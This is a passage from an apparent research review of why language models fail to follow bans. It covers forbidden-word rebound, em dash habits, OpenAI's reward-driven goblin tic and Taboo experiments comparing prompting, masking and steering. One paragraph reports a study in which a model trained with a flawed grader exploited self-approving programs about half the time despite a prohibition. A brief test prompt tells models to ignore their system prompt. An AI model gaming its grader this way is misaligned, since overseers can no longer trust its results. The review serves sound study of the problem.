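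The exclusions also affect the finding that bans reduced explicit mentions to zero. Of 408 outputs under the direct ban, 375 remained in the analysis. If the other 33 broke the ban, the violation rate was 8%, barely lower than the 10% for prompts that didn't mention the concept.

Testing a forbidden concept's effect directly requires weakening the concept inside the model and seeing whether the text changes. Candussio and colleagues do this in the game of Taboo by steering the model with sparse autoencoders, which split its internal states into more interpretable parts.

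### Rebound after a ban

Mann and colleagues tested whether distraction weakens suppression in models as it does in people. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, forbid a word, and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt calls for text about farm animals, forbids "sheep", and then discusses cows and pigs. The distractors are related text (semantic), grammatical filler with little content (syntactic), or restatements of the surrounding text (repetition). The researchers measured the forbidden word's probability after the distractor in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

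The figures support an immediate rebound but give less support to the claim that longer or related distractors intensify it. In eight of the nine models, the rebound fell to half its peak before the distractors reached the 23rd percentile of length. Semantic distractors produced the largest total rebound in only five of the nine.

The rebound fades with distance, whereas the white bear analogy predicts that it should strengthen as the distraction grows. Fading would be expected if a word becomes more likely just after it appears, whether or not it is banned, as Niu and colleagues found in their work on contextual entrainment. The figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations because their baseline is the word's probability after the longest distractors.

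They also switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that most strongly suppressed the word were mostly in layers 8 to 13, and those that most strongly amplified it were mostly in layers 12 to 17.

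### Heads that suppress copying

Some of that suppression could come from copy-suppression heads, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, such a head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. It responds to repetition in general, so it might help a model avoid a banned word named in the prompt even if the words "do not" have no effect on the head. Mann and colleagues suggest that these heads may counteract rebound, but they didn't test whether the suppressors they found in Llama work this way.

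Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied when models develop heads that suppress a repeated word during training. They used unfinished sentences that name one person once and another twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives a drink to somebody. The correct continuation is "Mary", not "John". The Pythia models suit this kind of study because their developers released copies saved throughout training.

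After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the Pythia model with 160 million weights preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, worse than chance. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later do most to suppress it put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second occurrence. That share was 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the early model. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in a model with 410 million parameters and 41% in one with 1 billion.

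In the smallest model, suppression became strong after about 2% of training. A finished model that repeats a forbidden word therefore probably has some suppression heads, but they may be too weak to outweigh other parts of the network. The experiment tested repeated names in small models, so it doesn't show that these heads enforce prohibitions.

### Whether models misread "not"

Two studies provide evidence against another possible explanation, that models break bans because they misunderstand the negation. Zhou and colleagues found that models are sensitive to "not", and Yoon and colleagues add evidence from an intervention. In Gemma 3-12B, inserting "not" into a question moved the internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted that direction, the model went back to the answer it had given without "not"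 in up to 49% of cases. They tested only cases in which the model had handled the negation successfully, so the result doesn't show what happens when it fails to.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found more signs of misreading in small models. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal worded with either "should" or "should not". A consistent model that agrees with one version will disagree with the other, so its agreement rates for the two versions should add up to about 100%.

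| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models (1 to 4 billion weights) | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 4 Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

Elkins and Chun count disagreement with a "should not" proposal as support for the action. By that count, the small models' support rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal contained "not". Their rate of agreement with the proposal as worded hardly changed. This could mean that they ignored the word "not", but a tendency to answer "disagree" to everything would produce the same pattern.

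The answer format may have added to the problem, because the models had to state a decision before giving their reasoning. Human coders checked 198 responses, and the reasoning contradicted the decision in 32% of the small models' responses, compared with 3% to 5% in the other groups. In some of these cases the model may have processed the sentence correctly and still begun with the wrong answer. Grok 4.1's support varied across the wordings by up to 20 percentage points with reasoning enabled and up to 47 without it.

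Some of the larger models' answers were also inconsistent in ways their averages don't show. In the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store, but agreed only 2% of the time that he should *not*.

Elkins and Chun point out that they tested how models judge proposals, not whether models obey instructions, and models may process "not" differently in the two cases. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 represented a concept much more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference was far smaller, or absent, when the prompt instead contained a statement such as "I often think about" or "I don't often think about" the concept.

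## Em dashes and goblins: two habits in deployed models

The experiments on forbidden words and concepts mostly used small open models and prompts written by researchers. Users of commercial chatbots meet the same problem when a model keeps using a mannerism they have asked it to drop. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, call such a mannerism a verbal tic, which they define as an expression or pattern that recurs with little connection to what the text needs at that point.

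The evidence is unusually good for two habits. An independent researcher counted em dashes in the output of 12 models, and OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward in their training.

### Banning markdown and banning the dash

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models from five developers for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Each model wrote on ten topics (three for Gemini 2.5 Pro) under two conditions, which produced about 240,000 words. The first condition's prompt contained no style rules. The second's did not mention dashes, but it asked for flowing prose and banned markdown, the notation that many websites and chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text.

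| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no ban | Em dashes per 1,000 words, markdown ban | Markdown features per 1,000 words, no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
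| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prompt banning markdown eliminated it in every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which still used 0.9 markdown features per 1,000 words. The prompt never mentioned punctuation, but its effect on em dashes ranged from almost none to near-total removal. The em dash rate fell by only 14% in GPT-4.1, by 80% in the newer GPT-5.4, which started from a much lower rate, and by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6.

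For comparison, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by human writers. The essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 therefore uses em dashes about three times as often as the average of this small sample, but less often than the essay with the highest rate.

The em dash is ordinary punctuation, so a model that uses one does not violate a ban on markdown. Freeburg therefore ran a second experiment on four models and added a third condition, in which the prompt banned markdown and also said "Do not use em dashes."

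| Model | No ban | Markdown ban | Markdown and em dash ban | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 100% |

The first two columns repeat conditions from the first experiment, so they also indicate how much the results vary between runs. GPT-5.4's rate without a ban was 1.43 the first time and 0.75 the second. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the contrast between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to be noise.

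Naming the dash lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 8.20 to 3.86 per 1,000 words, about a third of its rate without any ban. A user who asked for no em dashes would still find about four in a 1,000-word essay. Freeburg reports frequencies instead of violation rates, but if the dashes fell at random, about 98% of such essays would contain at least one, compared with 79% for DeepSeek V3.

The two models that used the most em dashes by default responded very differently to the same ban. Without the ban, Claude Opus 4.6 used almost three quarters as many em dashes as GPT-4.1, but with it, Claude Opus 4.6 used none. A model's default rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it can stop when asked. This rate is only loosely comparable to Rana's semantic pressure, though, because it is an average and doesn't show the probability of a dash at each point. The same average could come from a few places where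 a dash is almost certain or from many where it is merely possible, and an instruction would more easily remove the second kind.

Freeburg also asked four models for 5,000-word essays on three topics. In these, GPT-4.1 wrote 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without a ban and 6.97 with the explicit ban, a reduction of 50%, compared with 66% in the shorter essays. Freeburg's explanation is that long texts need more transitions. That would explain a larger total number of dashes, but it is less clear why it would raise the rate per 1,000 words.

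The ban's effect may instead have weakened as the essay got longer, which Gamage found for a ban on bullet points. Comparing the first thousand words of each essay with the last thousand would help distinguish the two explanations. With only three essays per condition, the difference could also be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, went from 12.91 to zero under either ban.

### Markdown or post-training

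Freeburg thinks the em dash habit begins with markdown. Much of the well-organized text on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where hyphens and rows of hyphens separate items and sections. A model trained on this text might learn to mark boundaries with dashes in general. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, because it is also legitimate punctuation. Preference training then strengthens the habit if the people who rate answers like prose that looks precise and organized.

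The em dash has no function in standard markdown, as Freeburg acknowledges, so the theory depends on models associating it with other kinds of dash. A simpler explanation is that post-training alone determines how often a model uses em dashes. Any model trained on English text can produce them, and what developers reward afterwards makes them common or rare.

Freeburg compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to look for a tendency that exists before post-training. The base version, which has had only pretraining, produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and 28 markdown features in total. The tuned version produced no em dashes and five markdown features. Freeburg concludes that pretraining creates a latent tendency, which Meta's post-training removed.

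The rate of 0.49 comes from four dashes in 8,186 words. If both versions had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base version's text about 5% of the time, and more often if dashes tended to occur together in one essay. At the human essays' average rate, a text of that length would contain about 26. The base model therefore used far fewer em dashes than people did, even though it had presumably read a lot of markdown. The four dashes show that the model could write them, which the simpler explanation also assumes.

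Other evidence fits a link with markdown better. Across the 12 models, the rates of em dashes and markdown in essays without a ban have a correlation of 0.57. This is suggestive, but the sample is small and several of the models come from the same family. The correlation could also arise if raters who like organized answers reward both habits. Em dashes nearly disappeared from Claude's essays when markdown was banned, which also suggests that the two habits are connected in those models. But this result contradicts the mechanism in Freeburg's theory, which predicts that em dashes would remain under such a ban.

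The theory can explain results like this too easily, because it can attribute frequent em dashes to post-training amplifying the tendency and infrequent ones to post-training suppressing it. Freeburg recognizes the problem and proposes a test, which nobody has run, on a model whose training text contained little markdown, such as one trained mostly on books or transcripts of speech. The theory predicts that such a model would use few em dashes even before post-training.

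The em dash habit may have other origins. Freeburg cites Sean Goedecke's suggestion that models learned the dash in digitized books from the nineteenth century, when writers used it most. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, mentions heavily edited professional prose and rewards for setting ideas off clearly. The dash may also sound educated to the people who rate answers. Freeburg objects that semicolons sound educated too and do not resist formatting bans in the same way, but the experiments provide no evidence about semicolons because they counted only em dashes and markdown features.

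Post-training better explains the differences between models. Models from different developers were probably trained on much of the same web text, yet their em dash rates range from zero to more than ten. OpenAI's rate fell from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Freeburg also cites a public post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often its models use em dashes in response to user preference. Without base versions of OpenAI's models, however, nobody outside the company can measure how much its post-training raised or lowered the rate.

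Research on vocabulary has reached a similar conclusion. Wu and colleagues describe a study that compared scientific abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-3.5. The researchers considered preference training a plausible cause of overused words such as "delve", but they could not establish the mechanism either.

### When ChatGPT began to obey

In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which are requests that users save once and that apply to later conversations. ChatGPT had previously ignored this instruction, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Altman called the change a "small-but-happy win", as quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*.

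The announcement came around the time of a new model. OpenAI's release note *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as "better at following your instructions". If that improvement caused the change, OpenAI had made the ban more effective without necessarily weakening the habit, and people who gave no such instruction would have noticed no difference.

OpenAI gave no figures for how often ChatGPT broke the instruction before or after the change. Freeburg's experiment allows a rough comparison because it tested GPT-4.1, released before the change, and GPT-5.4, released after it. Under an explicit ban, GPT-4.1 wrote 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 wrote none. But GPT-5.4 wrote only 0.75 per 1,000 words without a ban, so the ban had few to prevent. The drop could reflect better instruction-following, a weaker habit or both. Freeburg also put the ban in the request itself, so the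 experiment did not test custom instructions.

OpenAI continued to use prompts to suppress em dashes in its own products. In April 2026, it published the GPT-5.5 system prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reported that the prompt banned emojis and em dashes by default. The prompt also contained a much stranger ban, stated twice, on talking about goblins.

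### A reward that favoured goblins

The rule forbade GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Within days, OpenAI explained the rule in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The explanation shows in unusual detail how a habit arises, since developers seldom publish what they find in their own training runs.

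OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the rise alarming at the time, and it did not say how common the words had been before.

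Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for one, called Nerdy, described a playful and enthusiastic mentor who would use humour to deflate pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

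That concentration does not prove that training was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could bring out whimsical creatures by itself. OpenAI therefore looked at its reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Staff used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creatures.

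This percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how much higher the rewards were. The comparison also does not show whether the scoring system gave higher scores to goblins or to playful answers, which contained more of them. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in an answer and scoring it again would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI describes no such test. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because it raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer, including the parts that did not raise the score.

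Even a slight preference can build a habit if training applies it repeatedly. Suppose one reply in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training raises the odds of such a reply by half. After ten rounds, the odds are 58 times as high, and about one reply in 18 mentions a goblin. As goblins become more common, the scoring system has more examples to reward.

In a smaller experiment, the design of the reward affected a different habit, the repetition of phrases. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories by scoring them against a list of criteria. The model's score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, apparently because the judge did not penalize repetition. The model also began to insert stray foreign or meaningless tokens into its stories. A revised method that compared stories in pairs and used a curriculum lowered the repetition score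 to 7.52, below its starting point, without any rule against repetition.

### How the habit left its prompt

OpenAI applied the reward that favored creature mentions only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, staff tracked how often goblins and gremlins appeared during training with and without that prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. In the example above, if a reply without the prompt started with a 1 in 100,000 chance of mentioning a goblin, a 58-fold rise would take it to about 1 in 1,700. The habit would still be rare in any one conversation but noticeable across a product with many millions of users.

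The company then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often select good answers generated by a model and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, with or without a Nerdy prompt. It then produces more answers with goblins, some of which can enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

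Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced parts of this process in two small open models. They fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 answers that each mentioned a goblin, using one fixed system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%.

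The researchers explain the spread by a default persona, the character a model adopts when nobody gives it a role. On this view, training under a prompt that produces a persona close to the default changes the model's behaviour in every role, while training under an unusual role mainly changes its behaviour in that role. They measured the distance between prompts by comparing the model's internal states. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, the trained behaviour tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

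Zhao and colleagues used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as one of their training prompts. The goblin habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often than elsewhere. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding may arise because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI reported a similar relative increase with and without the prompt, but a large relative increase from a tiny starting rate adds very little in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model by imitation instead of with a reward in this experiment.

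Their other results suggest why repeated training matters. They trained some models on goblins in two stages, first without a system prompt and then with a particular one.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the particular prompt | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

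Much of the 68.0% comes from the first stage, which alone produced 46.4%. But the second stage added 21.6 points under other prompts, while the same training on a fresh model produced only 0.4%. Once a habit is part of a model's ordinary behaviour, further training in one role apparently strengthens it in other roles too. This fits OpenAI's account of the reused answers, which would have made goblins part of the model's ordinary behaviour before the next round of training. It does not prove that this happened at OpenAI, because goblins were far more concentrated in the small models' training.

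### A ban in the prompt for a model already in training

OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of all goblin mentions, so a drop of roughly that size would be expected if its users simply switched to other personalities.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT but still mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit persisted without the prompt that had brought it out. When employees noticed it in Codex, OpenAI added the ban to the system prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* also gives the ban's wording.

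OpenAI could add the ban to a finished model immediately, and it published a command that lets Codex users remove the ban and bring the goblins back. The ban allows creatures when they are relevant, an exception that would be hard to build into a mask. A mask would therefore stop a programmer from naming the goblins in a fantasy game. But the ban affects only products that include it. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction and recorded a rise in creature words across successive GPT models.

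OpenAI published no figures on how well the ban worked. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post by an outside user, describes a small test that collected ten answers from each model with the Codex prompt and ten without it. In one question, the models had to name a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, but neither did with the prompt. The ban appears to work in this simple case.

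Another question asked for a creature starting with "G" and told the model to ignore its system prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times without the Codex prompt and once with it, but GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times with the prompt and never without it. The GPT-5.4 result could be priming, since the Codex prompt names goblins in a ban that the question told the model to ignore. It could also be chance. If the prompt had no effect, all three "goblin" answers would come from the runs with the prompt about one time in ten.

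We can't learn much from either question about GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the instruction. The model never answered "goblin", with or without the prompt, and never mentioned goblins when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. A few dozen short conversations can easily fail to show a habit that is obvious across millions. The post's author first took the absence of goblins as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation.

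The Codex prompt also changed the models' answers when the user asked whether goblins were good or bad, apparently unintentionally. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" in all ten trials without the prompt and "good" in all ten with it. GPT-5.4's "bad" answers fell from eight to none. The prompt contains more than 3,500 words, so some other part of it may be responsible.

Zhao and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that an instruction can fail to override a trained habit, although their examples concern behavior rather than vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that gave full marks to programs that approved themselves. The trained model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit rewards. The prohibition had no measurable benefit, perhaps because the model did not connect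 the general rule with this trick.

### Removing the cause for later models

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. Its longer account describes filtering out data that contained creature words, while its post on X (OpenAI, 2026) describes removing only data where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts. The broader filter would also remove legitimate uses, such as fairy tales and questions about games, but the narrower one needs some way to judge relevance.

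Removing the reward stops training from favouring new mentions of goblins, but a model can still learn the habit from old answers. If the data is filtered but the reward remains, the habit could return. Neither change depends on the model obeying a rule. Unlike removing the reward, fine-tuning against lists of overused phrases targets the words themselves and can leave the original reward in place. Both changes help only the models that OpenAI trains afterwards.

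Zhao and colleagues tested another option, which keeps a habit in one role while preventing its spread. They added a penalty to the training objective:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x[D_KL(f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x))]

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which teaches the model to mention goblins under the training prompt. In the second, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, x is a user's request and s_ref is the reference prompt, which here means no system prompt. D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and E_x is the average over requests. This second term penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour but leaves it free to change under the training prompt.

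With the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt. Under other prompts, the rate fell from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mixing the original model's ordinary answers into the training data worked about equally well. If OpenAI had used such a method from the start, it might have kept a Nerdy personality that often mentioned goblins without affecting users who hadn't chosen it.

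A related penalty worked even better against cheating on the programming problems, cutting the rate to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, including the one under which a direct prohibition had failed. The model also kept most of the accuracy it had gained in training. A more common penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating, but the model lost most of that gain.

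Nobody has published comparable figures for OpenAI's own remedies. Tests of GPT-5.5 cannot produce them because its training began too early. Tests of newer models could, but Wu and colleagues searched for evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the latest releases. OpenAI's September note on the writing style of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gave goals and selected examples but no general rate of tics.

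A useful test would count creature words in a large sample of ordinary conversations with a newer model, with no ban in the prompt, and compare the rate with the rate in models from before GPT-5.1. It would also need to separate relevant mentions from irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues propose reporting both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which it is unwarranted, so that a model would not be penalized for mentioning a frog when the user asked about frogs.

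## The game of Taboo: one ban enforced by prompt, decoding and steering

In their Taboo experiment of July 2026, Candussio and colleagues compared prompts, decoding rules and steering as ways to enforce the same bans. OpenAI never published a comparison of its remedies for the goblin habit.

The researchers gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each card has a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words. The game is a hard test because the forbidden words are the most obvious ones to use in describing the target.

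### One card under five conditions

On one card, the word to describe is *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise. The forbidden words include the similar exclamation *caspita*, the word *meraviglia* ("wonder") and the interjection *per la miseria*.

In the condition with no ban, the prompt asks for a description of at most 30 words and doesn't show the list, which gives a rough measure of the learned prior. The prompted condition adds an instruction not to use the listed words or any word with the same root.

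In masking by word stem, a program reduces each forbidden word to its dictionary form and its stem (the word without its ending) before the model writes anything. *Meraviglia* and *meraviglioso* ("wonderful") share a stem, so one entry covers both. The program then blocks every token that begins with one of these forms, or that is itself the beginning of one, for the whole description.

On this card the mask blocks far too many tokens, because *per la miseria* contains the ordinary words *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). It blocks 2,171 of the 262,145 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, including unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width"). On the average card it blocks 469.

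Backtracking blocks a token only after the model has completed a banned word. If the model writes *caspita*, the program returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model choose again. *Per* and *la* remain available throughout.

The researchers ran the steering condition only on Gemma. They again left the forbidden words out of the prompt, and instead looked for an internal pattern that corresponds to each word and weakened it while the model wrote.

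### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

The internal state of a model at one token is a vector x of a few thousand numbers, and each number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much smaller network that translates x into a far longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries are called features, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the two steps as

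z = g(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function g keeps the entries above a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while few features are active. Row f of W_dec is the direction d_f that feature f contributes to the state.

To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen set one feature to a chosen value α, decode the result, and add back whatever part of x the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The whole operation reduces to

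x_new = x + (α − z_f) d_f

If a feature for *caspita* has an activity of 40 and α is 0, the formula subtracts 40 times the feature's direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A negative α pushes the state further from the concept, and a large positive α makes the model's output keep returning to it.

Candussio and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 65,000 features at layer 29 of Gemma's 34 layers. To find the feature for *caspita*, they ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is: caspita" and chose one feature based on the activity at that word's tokens.

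### Compliance

A description counted as correct if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same root, and not the target word itself.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking by word stem | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
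| Steering | 55.7% | | |

The paper also gives 56.7% for steering, but its table supports the lower figure. Of the steered descriptions, 31.4% contained a forbidden word, another 11.9% contained only a word related to one, and 1.0% revealed the target, which leaves 55.7%. The 56.7% figure probably comes from not subtracting the last group.

Without a ban, 52.1% of Gemma's descriptions contained a forbidden word, so the learned prior was clearly strong, but the prompt cut the share to a surprisingly low 2.6%. Rana's small model broke bans far more often at high semantic pressure, probably because many of his questions had only one right answer, whereas a description can avoid a word by using others. The two experiments also used different models. Candussio and colleagues didn't measure the prior of each forbidden word, so they can't tell whether the remaining failures came from the cards with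 the strongest priors.

Steering produced much lower compliance than prompting, but the steered model never received the list of forbidden words. Against the fair baseline of 34.0%, steering raised compliance by about 22 points. Nearly all of that gain came from fewer exact matches. The share of descriptions whose only fault was using a word related to a forbidden one hardly changed, from 12.3% to 11.9%.

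Even this gain may overstate how well steering works. Among the steered descriptions that people later read, 44.8% slipped into another language, most often English, French or Spanish, and a checker that looks for Italian stems will miss a forbidden word in English. Steering with randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement came from weakening the right concept rather than from general disruption. Without that control, the result is only modest evidence that the features caused Gemma to use the forbidden words.

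### Why a mask can give away the answer

The decoding rules kept out nearly all the forbidden words. Masking allowed none in any model. Backtracking allowed none in Gemma, but in gpt-oss-20b forbidden words appeared in 1.5% of descriptions written with reasoning and 0.5% of those written without it. In most of the failures under these rules, the description contained the target word rather than a forbidden word.

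| Descriptions containing the target | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.5% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| Ban in the prompt | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Masking by word stem | 1.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 3.6% | 17.5% | 12.4% |

A model describing "carpenter" might assign a probability of 0.6 to "wood" as the next word, 0.2 to "carpenter" and 0.1 to "furniture". If the card forbids "wood" and "furniture", the mask removes both and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises "carpenter" from 0.2 to 0.67. These models decoded greedily, so the model would then write "carpenter", the answer to the riddle. Backtracking has the same effect one step later, after the model has written "wood" and the program has rejected it.

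The target word is likely to rank just behind the forbidden words, because it is closely related to them and the prompt has just named it. Niu and colleagues found that a word's appearance in the prompt is enough to make the model more likely to produce it, an effect called contextual entrainment.

The mask accounts for only part of the 17.5%. The paper lists only two prompts, one with the ban and one without, and the decoding runs presumably used the one without. If so, gpt-oss-20b already gave away 12.9% of the targets without any constraint, and the mask added fewer than five points. The clearest increase is for backtracking with reasoning, from 4.1% to 12.4%, or from 8 cards to 24.

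Neither prompt tells the model not to use the target word, though the request to make the word guessable implies it. Showing the model a list of forbidden words seems to make the implication clearer, since leaks in gpt-oss-20b without reasoning fell from 12.9% to 3.1%. An operator who relies on decoding rules could fix this leak by adding the target to the blocked words, but a model blocked from its most likely words may fail in other ways.

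### What visible reasoning adds

By default, gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before its final answer. To turn reasoning off, the researchers began the reply with a marker that opens the final answer. With the ban in the prompt, reasoning raised compliance from 72.2% to 97.4%, the largest effect in the experiment apart from the ban and the decoding rules. Exact violations fell from 16.0% to 1.0%.

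Reasoning could help here because the description is short enough (at most 30 words) for the model to draft it, compare it with the list and replace any forbidden words before answering. The model can also choose a different approach from the start, whereas a mask acts only when the forbidden word would come next. With reasoning, the prompt worked better than both decoding rules because the model avoided almost as many forbidden words and gave away fewer targets.

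However, the researchers applied a repetition penalty of 1.2 only in the run with reasoning, to prevent endless loops. Such a penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, including those in the prompt in common implementations. Because the prompt contained the forbidden words, the penalty may have acted as a weak mask on them. Nobody has run the comparison with equal penalties.

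Tests on other models also suggest caution. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the weights and prompts the same. The models were tested on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check. With reasoning on, compliance with rules about forbidden words improved at some model sizes and worsened at others, while compliance with a ban on commas consistently worsened. Across all the rules, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, though the average pass rate dropped by at most 3.5 points.

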